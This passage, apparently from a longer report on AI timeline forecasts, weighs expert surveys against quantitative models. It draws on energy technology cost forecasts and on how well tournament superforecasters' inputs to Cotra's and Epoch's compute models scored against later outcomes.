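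### Whether surveys are independent of the models

When a survey and a compute-based model give similar dates, they count as two pieces of evidence only if the respondents did not get their dates from the model. If an analyst weights the survey and the model equally, but a fifth of the respondents have adopted the model's curve, the model's real weight is 60%.

This kind of copying is probably limited in AI Impacts' surveys. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents had thought extensively about the timing of smarter-than-human AI, and it seems unlikely that many of the others had read Cotra's report. Some may have absorbed its dates from the news or from colleagues. Regular forecasters, and the professional forecasters and AI policy specialists on a panel like LEAP, are much more likely to read such models. Karnofsky's forecast, which drew directly on Cotra's, is an extreme case.

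Earlier surveys may also influence later ones. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, mentions that the invitations linked to past results. Anyone who followed the link could have seen an old median and anchored on it. The HLMI median still fell by 13 years in 2023, though anchoring may have made the fall smaller.

Surveyed researchers can share a timeline model's errors even if they have never read it, because they and the modellers have watched the same AI systems improve. The researchers' shift towards earlier dates since 2022 is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had relied on different evidence. It does show that people who do not build timeline models also changed their forecasts.

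### Who answers, and how carefully

With a response rate of 15%, the result could be skewed if people who expected HLMI sooner were more likely to respond. Suppose half of all researchers give HLMI an 80% chance by some date and the other half give it 20%, so the true average is 50%. If the first half are twice as likely to respond, the survey will report 60%. One participant in a discussion of the extinction questions, under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought that even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the invitation mentioned only progress in AI. A bias of ten percentage points would matter, but the effects of question wording are much larger.

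A reader of *2022 AI expert survey results* asked whether the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for its concern about AI risk, had attracted sympathetic respondents, and was told that there were probably no data on selection bias. AI Impacts has since reported that it tried different logos in 2022 and found no consistent effect on response rates, though this was not a careful experiment. In 2023 it also looked up details of people who had not responded. People with a first degree from Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate, and those who did respond expected HLMI earlier than other respondents, so correcting for this would move the median earlier.

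The choice of whom to invite may have the same effect. AI Impacts finds researchers through their publications, and Portfolio reports that staff of the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented in 2024 because those companies now publish less. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found those in universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those in the companies. Company staff can see unreleased systems, but they have careers and often money invested in rapid progress, so including more of them would not necessarily make the forecast more accurate. People who are optimistic about AI may be more likely to enter the field, which would make the forecasts from every survey of AI researchers too early.

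Respondents spend little time on their answers. The survey takes about 15 minutes, and each person gives three numbers for each of four tasks, gives three more for HLMI or full automation, and answers questions about risks, which leaves less than a minute for each number. Grace and colleagues had to discard answers from 206 people who gave a milestone a lower probability of arriving by a later date than by an earlier one, which is impossible. These people were about 7% of those who answered such questions, and others may have been just as careless without making a visible mistake.

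More time would not give AI researchers expertise in forecasting. They know which methods work and where their systems fail, which should help them predict the next few years. But the date of HLMI also depends on investment, chip supply, politics and the pace of scientific discovery over decades, and they have no special training in predicting these. Grace and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and they take the size of the wording effects as evidence that the answers are unreliable.

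Surveys can still correct some of the weaknesses of models. Cotra, Davidson and the AI 2027 forecasters each chose a few key inputs, and an error in one input could change the whole forecast. A survey draws on thousands of people with different specialities, some of whom will have noticed obstacles that no model includes. If their mistakes are partly independent, averaging their answers removes some of the error. AI Impacts makes its sampling rule public and doesn't pick respondents for their opinions, whereas a small group of forecasters often consists of people who already take early dates seriously.

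Grace also argues that policymakers can't avoid guessing. A government that decides to wait before regulating AI has in effect made a forecast, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever is in charge. She agrees that the survey's numbers are rough and that good quantitative models would be preferable where they exist. Her argument is a reason to consult researchers, but not to prefer their median forecast to a carefully built model.

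AI Impacts could test how much two of these weaknesses matter. Grace suggests paying some researchers far more than $50 to take part, which would show whether those who normally decline hold different views. AI Impacts could also pay a random group to spend a day on the HLMI question, showing them both formats and both wordings. If their answers became consistent and settled near one of the existing medians, that median would deserve more trust.

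## Forecasts of other technologies, scored against what happened

Where good quantitative models exist, Grace would rather rely on them than on surveys. Most AI timeline forecasts can't be checked yet because their dates are still ahead, so energy technologies offer a better test of whether she is right. Analysts record what solar panels and wind power cost each year, and forecasters have predicted those costs both by asking experts and by extrapolating trends. The extrapolations did better in the main comparison of the two methods, but nearly all the forecasts overestimated costs.

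### Wright's law and Moore's law

In 1936 Theodore Wright showed that aircraft took fewer hours of labour to build as total production grew. Under *Wright's law*, the cost of one unit depends on how many units the industry has ever made:

C = C₀(P/P₀)^(−α),

where P is cumulative production and C₀ is the cost when it stood at P₀. Each doubling of P cuts the cost by the same proportion, 1 − 2^(−α), which economists call the *learning rate*. Suppose a solar panel costs $100 when the industry has made a million of them, and the learning rate is 20%. The panel will cost $80 after two million and $64 after four million.

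*Moore's law*, in the general form that forecasters use, makes cost depend on time alone:

C = C₀e^(−mt).

Under Wright's law, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas under Moore's law the price falls at the same rate whatever the government does. But both laws give the same forecast as long as production grows exponentially at a steady rate. With a 20% learning rate and production that doubles every three years, the cost falls by 20% every three years, or about 7% a year. If production then slowed and took six years to double, a technology that started at $100 would cost $80 after those six years under Wright's law, but $64 under Moore's law fitted to the old trend.

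Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these and four other laws on 62 technologies, from computer memory to beer. They fitted each law to the data up to a given year, used it to forecast later costs, and compared the forecasts with what happened, which is called *hindcasting*. They measured errors on a logarithmic scale, so a forecast of twice the true cost counts as much as a forecast of half. Wright's law did best, with Moore's close behind because production of almost every technology had grown roughly exponentially. The test slightly favours Wright's law, which predicts cost from production, because it used actual production figures that a real forecaster would also have to predict.

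A law that combined the two fitted past costs well but predicted new ones badly, much as estimated weights often predict worse than equal ones. Nagy and colleagues also found that errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. Choosing the right law therefore matters less than knowing whether the technology follows any law closely.

The errors also grow as forecasts look further ahead. Using data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that electricity from home solar panels would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030. They expected a typical error of about a factor of two in either direction for 2020 and a factor of five for 2030.

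### Experts and models on 2019 costs

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, checked forecasts from experts and models against actual costs in 2019. They collected the expert forecasts from earlier elicitations and generated the others from four models, using only data that would have been available at the time. Some of the models predicted costs from deployment, as in Wright's law, and others from time, as in Moore's law.

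CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?*, a summary on the European Union's research portal, lists six technologies for which forecasts could be compared with what happened: nuclear electricity, solar panels, onshore wind, offshore wind, and two kinds of electrolysis cell, which split water to make hydrogen. The forecasts extended at most ten years ahead.

The 2019 cost fell within the models' 5–95% ranges much more often than within the experts'. The models' medians were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. But the forecast medians were higher than the actual cost for five of the six. Meng and colleagues think this is probably because of policies and market forces that changed the whole energy sector, which neither past data nor expert opinion had captured.

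The models' ranges may have done better because they were wider, rather than because they contained better information. A wide range includes more outcomes however little the forecaster knows. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of 2030 costs for ten technologies, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. These experts seem to have been overconfident in the same way as the people in laboratory studies. However, the width of the ranges can't explain why the models' medians were also closer to the outcomes.

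Six technologies is a small sample, though. If experts and models were equally good, the models would still have the closer median for at least five of the six about 11% of the time. That calculation also assumes the six are independent, but two are forms of wind power, two are electrolysis cells, and all may have benefited from the same support for clean energy. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, an account of the study by the Italian climate research centre CMCC, includes the researchers' warning that the result doesn't show models to be better in most cases. It also notes that some expert forecasts did include the actual cost.

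In a later review, *Informed investments in clean energy technologies*, Trancik, Baker and colleagues (2025) similarly found that data-based models had outperformed experts in the first few comparisons. They called for more comparisons with a larger set of technologies.

### What wind experts got wrong

In *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021), Wiser, Rand and colleagues had the unusual chance to check their own earlier survey of experts. In 2015 they had asked wind experts to forecast the lifetime cost of electricity from a typical new wind farm, including construction, operation and finance. The experts gave a median forecast and a low-cost case, with only a 10% chance that the cost would be lower still.

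Between 2014 and 2019, costs fell by 28–36% for onshore wind and 28–49% for offshore wind, depending on the estimate. Both falls were much larger than the median expert had expected even in the low-cost case. Wiser and colleagues had told the experts to ignore changes in interest rates and materials prices. These changes did help lower costs, but they explain only a small part of the gap. The experts had expected turbines to get bigger and thought this would reduce costs the most, but they underestimated how quickly it would happen. In the first five of the sixteen years to 2030, turbines completed almost half of the growth that the experts had forecast for the whole period.

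A learning curve would also have underestimated the fall in onshore wind costs. The long-run learning rate for onshore wind is 10–20%, which is consistent with the experts' median forecast, but the actual rate from 2014 to 2019 was 35–46%. Offshore wind costs rose between 2000 and 2014, so an extrapolation would probably have predicted a further rise. The experts correctly expected offshore costs to fall, but underestimated by how much.

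Wiser and colleagues concluded that, for wind, there is no reason to think elicitation less accurate than other methods. This is in tension with the six-technology comparison, which included both onshore and offshore wind. The difference may be partly because Wiser and colleagues compared the experts with a single learning rate, while Meng and colleagues' models produced ranges. A model can also be more accurate than experts across a group of technologies without being more accurate on each one. The offshore case shows that experts have an advantage when they have good reason to believe that the trend is about to change.

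In 2020, 140 experts answered a second survey. They expected costs in 2050 to be lower than experts had predicted in 2015, by 43% for onshore wind, 54% for offshore turbines fixed to the seabed and 45% for floating ones. The percentage fall they expected from 2020 onwards was about the same as in the earlier survey. They had accepted the lower starting point but did not expect costs to keep falling at the recent pace. Their onshore forecast implies a learning rate of about 13%, close to the long-run average.

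That may turn out to be right, since a burst of progress can end. But the forecast for 2050 had roughly halved after five years of data, so the uncertainty in 2015 was clearly larger than most of the experts had thought.

Wiser and colleagues also examined which experts had made the most accurate forecasts in 2015. Accuracy did not depend on the type of employer. For offshore wind, people the researchers had identified beforehand as leading experts were more accurate, and for onshore wind, people with broad knowledge did better than specialists in components. The more accurate experts had also left a wider gap between their median and low-cost estimates. Acknowledging uncertainty seems to have helped them, but the link may be partly mechanical, because costs fell sharply and anyone who had extended the range downward came closer to the outcome.

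### Why forecasts err on one side

Experts have mostly underestimated the prospects of solar and wind, although one might expect them to exaggerate the prospects of technologies they work on. They have continued to do so despite evidence to the contrary. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, cites recent studies in which many projections were still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

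Trancik and colleagues discuss a *pessimism hypothesis*, that experts pay too much attention to obstacles and overlook ways around them. They add that people may be bad at judging changes that accumulate. The high-school students who guessed far too low when they multiplied the numbers from one to eight had a similar difficulty. Experts may also worry about their reputations. Ajay Gambhir, who studies energy costs, told Quartz that experts who forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years risk "getting laughed out of the room", even though solar costs have fallen that fast.

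Formulas fitted to past costs were also too pessimistic, and none of these explanations applies to them. So at least some of the error must come from progress speeding up, which would have been hard for anyone to foresee.

Forecasts for other technologies have been too optimistic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results from its 2022 tournament for questions about hydrogen made with renewable electricity and about direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

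| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Domain experts' median | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts expected hydrogen to cost less than half of what it did and direct air capture to remove sixty times as much carbon dioxide as it did. Both forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters' and too optimistic, so these experts don't fit the pessimism hypothesis.

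One possible reason is that companies announce far more than they build. *The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) reports that 520 gigawatts of electrolysis projects had been announced worldwide by 2024, but only 20 gigawatts had reached a final investment decision. Forecasters who assumed that all the announced projects would be built would have expected the extra construction to lower costs.

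Trancik and colleagues name nuclear power and bioenergy with carbon capture as other cases where forecasters expected too much. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of cost and production data for each technology, and Meng and colleagues needed both observed costs and earlier expert forecasts. Technologies that never got beyond a few pilot plants seldom have such data, so comparisons easily leave them out. Some of the apparent pessimism in the record may therefore come from scoring mostly technologies that succeeded. Davidson had the same worry about his examples of ambitious research fields.

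### Asking experts about the technology instead of its cost

Forecasters can also combine experts and models by giving each a different job. In a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, but don't forecast costs. The forecaster uses past technologies with similar characteristics to turn these ratings into a range of learning rates, then projects the cost with Wright's law. Solar panels are simple and nearly identical everywhere, so they should get cheaper quickly as production grows. A nuclear plant is complex and engineers often adapt it to its site, so its costs should fall slowly or even rise.

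This is attractive because an engineer can examine a design today, long before its price in 2040 is known. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (Mueller, Steffen and Schmidt, 2026) applies such ratings to geothermal power and describes its approach as a more accurate way to forecast costs than expert elicitation. Past costs can't fully test that claim, because anyone who rates solar panels today already knows how cheap they became. A fairer test would fix the ratings for technologies that are still young and later compare the forecasts with actual costs.

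Mueller and colleagues assembled data on all 514 geothermal power plants built since 1950, 206 of them with known costs. They estimated a global learning rate of −20%, though the 90% confidence interval runs from −41% to −3%. A rate of −20% means that costs rose by about 20% with each doubling of capacity. Developers used the best sites first, and what a drilling crew learns about one reservoir is of limited use at another.

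Two newer designs are meant to avoid these problems. One fractures the rock artificially, and the other circulates fluid through sealed wells. The experts rated both as more complex than existing plants and as needing about the same amount of customisation or slightly less. Mueller and colleagues concluded that neither is likely to bring rapid cost reductions worldwide. In 2024 the International Energy Agency had projected, based on an expert elicitation, that geothermal costs could fall by up to 80% by 2035. It should be clear by then which forecast was closer.

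However, the learning rate depends on which plants are included. Mueller and colleagues estimated a rate of +18% for the United States, which has large uniform reservoirs and an oil and gas industry, although the estimate is very uncertain. A forecaster would expect costs to fall based on American plants, but to rise based on plants worldwide. Forecasters have to judge which plants are relevant to the next one, much as they have to choose a reference class for AGI.

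### Same learning rate, different forecast

Atouife and Jenkins show that a forecaster who is sure of the learning rate can still get very different answers. Their example is the stack, the core of an electrolyser. The two main kinds are alkaline stacks, which use cheap materials such as nickel, and proton exchange membrane (PEM) stacks, which need platinum and iridium. By the end of 2024, the world had installed 22.6 gigawatts of alkaline stacks and 1.1 gigawatts of PEM stacks.

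Suppose PEM stacks cost $600 per kilowatt and the learning rate is 20%. Halving the cost takes 3.1 doublings of cumulative capacity, or 8.6-fold growth. Cumulative capacity must therefore rise from 1.1 to about 9.5 gigawatts if PEM manufacturers learn only from PEM stacks, or from 23.7 to about 204 gigawatts if both kinds of stack share one learning curve. Atouife and Jenkins put the spending needed at about $3 billion in the first case and about $60 billion in the second.

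Sharing knowledge makes a cost target more expensive to reach because the shared curve starts from a much larger total, so each doubling takes longer. But alkaline sales also count toward those doublings, so PEM buyers don't have to pay for all of them.

Whether the curves are separate or shared affects the result more than the learning rate does. With separate curves, raising the learning rate from 15% to 25% cuts the PEM capacity needed from about 21 to 6 gigawatts, a factor of between three and four. Switching to the shared curve changes it by a factor of more than 20. Similarly, titotal found that in AI 2027's model, the assumed shape of the growth curve affected the forecast date far more than the starting measurement did.

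Atouife and Jenkins think some knowledge probably passes between the two kinds of stack, but not all of it. They recommend running several structures instead of relying on one. A planner who wants a single forecast must then decide how much weight to give each structure, so the forecast depends on subjective judgement even when the model is built from measured costs. As with the AI anchors, those weights can't be probabilities that a structure is correct if the truth lies between the structures.

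### Scoring older forecasts

Expert forecasts have been no better outside energy. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts*, write that retrospective reviews have found many expert forecasts of technologies' cost and performance inaccurate and often seriously overconfident. The usual test is whether the actual value fell inside the range the expert gave, and it did so too rarely. Like Sievert and colleagues, they propose a hybrid method to fix this.

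That test works for quantities, but forecasts of events, such as those in RAND's 1964 Delphi study, are harder to score. At least three-quarters of Gordon and Helmer's automation panel expected a machine to score above 150 on an IQ test by 2000, which was clearly too optimistic because no machine could do it by then. But the study's median date of 1975 for reliable weather forecasts could count as a success or a failure, depending on how many days ahead the forecasts must cover and how often they may be wrong.

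Even when the event is clear, a panel's quartiles are a poor basis for scoring its forecast, because they measure how much the members disagreed, not how unsure each one was.

### What carries over to AI

The energy record gives AI forecasters some reason to start from a measured trend and a stronger reason to widen their ranges. Experts' ranges were too narrow in both the six-technology comparison and the 2015 wind survey, and nothing suggests that AI experts avoid this error. The direction of the errors is less useful because it varied by technology. Solar forecasts were too pessimistic, but forecasts for hydrogen and direct air capture were too optimistic, so the solar record doesn't justify moving every AI date earlier.

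The best energy models also have an advantage over compute-based AI forecasts because they predict cost by extrapolating cost. A compute-based forecast also depends on an estimate of the compute required, which can't be tested against the energy record. CMCC points out that experts are often the only source of information about emerging technologies, because nobody has collected the data yet. For the same reason, forecasters have to rely on experts to estimate the compute requirement for transformative AI.

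The timescales also differ. Many AI forecasts cover several decades, but Meng and colleagues scored forecasts made no more than ten years ahead, and Wiser and colleagues thought five years was perhaps too soon to judge a survey that looked to 2050.

The most important difference is how quickly forecasters can learn from their mistakes. A wind expert who forecasts costs for every year to 2050 can check the forecast against actual costs each year, and by 2019 costs had clearly diverged from the 2015 forecasts. Someone who forecasts the arrival of transformative AI gets almost no feedback until it arrives. Suppose one forecaster gives it a 20% chance by 2039 and another gives it 5%. If 2039 passes without it, the odds shift toward the more sceptical forecaster by a factor of only 1.2, because that forecaster gave this outcome a 95% chance and the other gave it 80%. Arrival by 2039 would shift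 the odds fourfold toward the less sceptical forecaster, but by then the forecast would have lost most of its use.

AI forecasters can gain some of the energy analysts' advantage by also predicting quantities that researchers measure every year, such as the price of computation, the size of the largest training runs and benchmark scores. A model that gets these right could still be wrong about how much computation advanced AI requires, but one that gets them badly wrong needs correcting long before the date it forecasts.

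## AI forecasts compared input by input and scored

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked skilled forecasters about several inputs to Cotra's model, including the price of computation and the cost of the largest training run. Comparing their answers with hers shows which inputs caused the disagreement, and some of the forecasts can now be checked. The forecasters greatly underestimated spending on AI, while Cotra expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did.

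### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The institute collected these answers in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which ran from June to October 2022. It recruited 169 people, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on subjects such as AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons and climate change. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first forecast alone, then joined an online group of their own type. Each group of superforecasters later merged with a group of experts, and the members debated again and submitted new forecasts. The institute promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

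According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 1%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. If the groups had disagreed mainly because they knew different facts, sharing those facts should have narrowed the gap. It seems more likely that they interpreted much of the same evidence differently, and a single probability doesn't show where their interpretations differed.

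### Superforecasters' inputs in Cotra's model

Rose Hadshar, working with the institute, put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and left the rest of it unchanged. Only 31 or 32 superforecasters had answered each of the relevant questions.

| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
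| Costliest training run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Time for spending on that run to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the compute required | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |

Cotra's figure for FLOP per dollar comes from her 2022 update. It is almost ten times the figure in her 2020 report because she allowed for better chips, discounts for large buyers and fuller use of the hardware. Her 2.5-year doubling time for spending reflects doubling every two years until 2040 and slower growth after that.

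*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* gives the results.

| Inputs | Probability by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters' medians | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters' most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters' most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Spending growth made the most difference. At Cotra's rate, $1 billion doubles ten times by 2050 and becomes about $1 trillion, although her limit of 1% of GDP would hold it to around half that. At the superforecasters' rate, $35 million doubles about three times and becomes $300 million. The superforecasters expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did, but this doesn't make up for the lower spending, because her model limits the total improvement to a factor of 1,000 for the medium-horizon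 anchor. Their rate would reach that limit in 16 years.

Hadshar's most aggressive case combines the superforecasters' 5th percentile for hardware costs with their 95th percentiles for spending and algorithmic progress. She treats the range between the aggressive and conservative cases as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval. If the errors in the three inputs were independent, all three would rarely be that extreme at once, so the range should be wider than a 90% interval. Even so, the aggressive case gives a lower probability than Cotra's inputs at all three dates.

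The experts' forecasts were about an order of magnitude closer to Cotra's than the superforecasters' were, but produced much the same output, except in the experts' most aggressive case, which gave 51% by 2050.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the questions. The institute asked for a chip's retail price, but Cotra estimated what a large company would pay. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the gap in FLOP per dollar. Cotra also counted unreleased systems, which she thought might cost two to eight times as much to train as published ones. The tournament's question covered them too, but the forecasters didn't mention them. Multiplying their $35 million by eight gives $280 million, which is close to Cotra's conservative figure of $300 million but still well below $1 billion.

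Cotra estimated spending by working backwards from what companies could afford and would have reason to pay, while many of the forecasters started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. Some teams argued that the cost of the largest runs had stayed at around $10 million for years, or that companies would run short of training data. One team pointed out that an earlier trend in computing would have put the cost of the largest experiment at about $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies' budgets. It was reasonable to reject that trend, but growth could be far slower and still much faster than one doubling every eight years.

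### What the institute did not ask

The institute didn't ask the superforecasters how much compute transformative AI would require, so the 2090 median combines their views on three kinds of input with Cotra's distribution of training requirements, which they might well have rejected.

The superforecasters' median inputs imply that a project could afford about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2050, roughly 10,000 times less than in Cotra's model. Someone who accepted those inputs but thought transformative AI needed 10,000 times less compute than Cotra assumes would therefore get a probability for 2050 close to hers. A factor of 10,000 is large, but Cotra's anchors span 13 orders of magnitude. Hadshar acknowledges that the superforecasters' inputs are compatible with very early dates if the compute requirements are low enough.

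In a survey at the end of the tournament, the superforecasters gave a median probability of 3.75% to TAI by 2070, whereas Cotra's model with their inputs gave about 35%. But the survey defined TAI as a year in which world output is more than 15% above its previous peak, while Cotra's model estimates whether someone could afford to train a transformative system. Such a system might exist for years before output grew that fast, if it ever did.

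In the same survey, the superforecasters also gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070, where AGI meant cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, or an equally profound transformation. Asking about capability instead of economic growth therefore narrows the gap with the model to 22 percentage points. The remaining gap probably reflects a real rejection of the model, since comments during the tournament suggested that participants wouldn't accept its assumptions.

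Their answers weren't very consistent, however. The superforecasters' median probability of growth above 15% was 3.75% by 2070 but 3% by 2100, and the experts' was 16% by 2070 but 10% by 2100, though a later deadline can't make the event less likely. About 26% of superforecasters gave AGI by 2070 a probability of at least 50%, but 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072. Two extra years can hardly explain that difference, so the wording must have affected the answers, as it did in AI Impacts' surveys. The exact size of the gap between 3.75% and 35% therefore doesn't mean much, though its direction is clear enough.

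### The same exercise on Epoch's model

Hadshar repeated the exercise with the *Direct Approach*, an interactive model that Epoch AI released in May 2023. It estimates the compute requirement from *scaling laws* (measured relationships between the compute used to train AI systems and their performance) rather than from biology. She replaced Epoch's inputs for spending and algorithmic progress.

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
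|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6- to 4.5-fold | 1.2- to 1.6-fold | 1.4- to 1.7-fold |
| Median date for TAI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Probability by 2050 | 70% | 38% | 49% |
| Probability by 2100 | 80% | 66% | 74% |

The ranges are 80% intervals for Epoch and 90% intervals for the tournament, so they aren't directly comparable. But for spending growth, the highest rate in the superforecasters' wider interval is still only a third of the lowest rate in Epoch's. Spending growth again caused the largest change in the output, closely followed by algorithmic progress. (Hadshar's tables disagree about Epoch's range for algorithms, and one of them gives a gain of 2.2- to 5.6-fold.)

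With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median TAI date of about 2090 and Epoch's gives 2065. The 25-year difference comes from the parts of the models that the superforecasters' answers didn't replace, mainly the compute requirement and, in Epoch's model, the price of compute. The superforecasters themselves gave TAI less than a 4% chance by 2070, so neither date is their own forecast.

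The comparison slightly favours Epoch, which extrapolated from research published after the tournament closed in October 2022, while the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT came out. The superforecasters were also asked for their judgements, whereas Epoch's staff said that the defaults illustrated a trend and weren't their all-things-considered forecasts.

### How the forecasters scored

Epoch's estimates for 2023 showed that the superforecasters' median for the largest training run in 2024 was already too low. The price of compute was also outside their 90% interval, while Cotra's price estimate was wrong by less. Her better forecast of spending is unsurprising because she had studied what AI companies could pay, but the superforecasters had two more years of evidence and were forecasting an earlier date. When Cotra updated her views in 2022, she had become less confident that there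 would be a $1 billion training run by 2025.

By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, counting each date separately. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual results on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

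| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU, multiple-choice questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the experts by a factor of about 65, the product of the four ratios. But all four outcomes depended on how quickly language models improved, so someone who was wrong about that was likely to be wrong on every question. A factor of three or four is closer to what the results can support.

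Forecasters had made this kind of mistake before. Sarma and colleagues describe an experiment that the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt ran between 2021 and 2023, in which AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress on benchmarks. On tests such as MATH, the results fell in "the far right tail of their predicted distributions". The tournament's participants could have learned from the first of those results, but apparently didn't learn enough from it.

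Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extrapolated the current trend. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. This gave weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but not that it beat trend extrapolation. The institute notes that the algorithms benefited from the choice of questions, since many concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The result is a good reason to check any forecast against the trend, as the energy record also suggests, but it doesn't show that extrapolation would work for an unprecedented change.

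The institute had also hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to trust, but it found no significant correlation between that accuracy and participants' long-run forecasts. More and less accurate participants held similar views about the risks up to 2100, so giving the accurate ones more weight, as Cooke's method does, would hardly change the combined forecast. The test was fairly weak, though, because the average scores of the most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations. A score based on 38 mostly uneventful questions also depends a lot on luck, which could hide a modest relationship.

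More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and domain experts at 9%.

### The growth rate that Cotra underestimated

Cotra's assumed growth rates can also be compared with data. In 2023, Tom Davidson published a new version of her model that allowed for AI speeding up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025, John Crox compared that version's inputs with measurements by Epoch AI, and Astral Codex Ten applies his findings to Cotra's forecast as well. Effective compute had grown by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed about 3.6.

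If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then ten successive factors of ten take

10 ÷ log₁₀ g years.

A ten-billion-fold increase in compute takes 18 years at a growth rate of 3.6 times a year and just under 10 years at 10.7 times a year. That increase is slightly less than the gap between the leading model of 2020 and the median of Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, so an error in the yearly rate that may look modest moves the date by about eight years.

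Most of the error was in algorithmic progress. Cotra and Davidson came fairly close on spending and the price of compute, but expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, whereas Epoch measured a threefold improvement. They also left out the increase in how long developers run each training job. Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each contributed:

| Assumption | Yearly growth | Time for ten factors of ten |
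|---|---|---|
| Cotra's and Davidson's rates | 3.6 | 18 years |
| Algorithms improve at the rate measured on ImageNet | 4.8 | 15 years |
| Algorithms improve at Epoch's rate | 8.3 | 11 years |
| All of Epoch's rates | 10.7 | 10 years |

Cotra relied mainly on the OpenAI study of ImageNet that Davidson also used, in which algorithms improved about 1.7-fold a year. She then lowered the rate by judgement, reasoning that researchers can improve faster on a narrow test than on the general abilities of a transformative model. That adjustment accounts for about three years of the difference in the table. The choice of task accounts for about four more, because later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones like ImageNet, where researchers had already made the simplest improvements.

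Cotra had warned readers that there was "massive room for judgment" in the adjustment. The blogger nostalgebraist noticed the weakness at the time, mostly as an aside to an argument about Moore's law. The superforecasters did slightly better than Cotra on this input. Their halving time of 1.6 years implies that algorithms improve about 1.5-fold a year, although their question covered only image recognition. Each side was closer on the input that most affected the other's error.

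The comparison with 3.6 may make Cotra's model look better than it should for later years. That figure seems to describe the early 2020s, when her model has spending rising quickly towards $1 billion. Her rates for the years just after 2025 multiply to growth of only about 2.4 times a year, and at that pace an increase of ten orders of magnitude would take 26 years.

Correcting the rate also raises a problem with her limit on algorithmic progress. At threefold a year from 2020, progress would reach the medium-horizon anchor's 1,000-fold limit by 2026. A forecaster who adopts the measured rate must also decide whether the limit was too low, and can't tell from six years of fast progress where it will end.

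Even the past rate is uncertain, because gains in efficiency are hard to measure. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a given level of capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. The usual threefold estimate uses data from 2012 to 2023 and covers only pre-training, the main phase in which a model learns from a large body of data. The higher estimate also includes later refinements. It tracks the compute developers need to reproduce abilities that another system already has, which may be much easier than creating new ones, so it would be wrong to use it as the frontier growth rate in Cotra's model.

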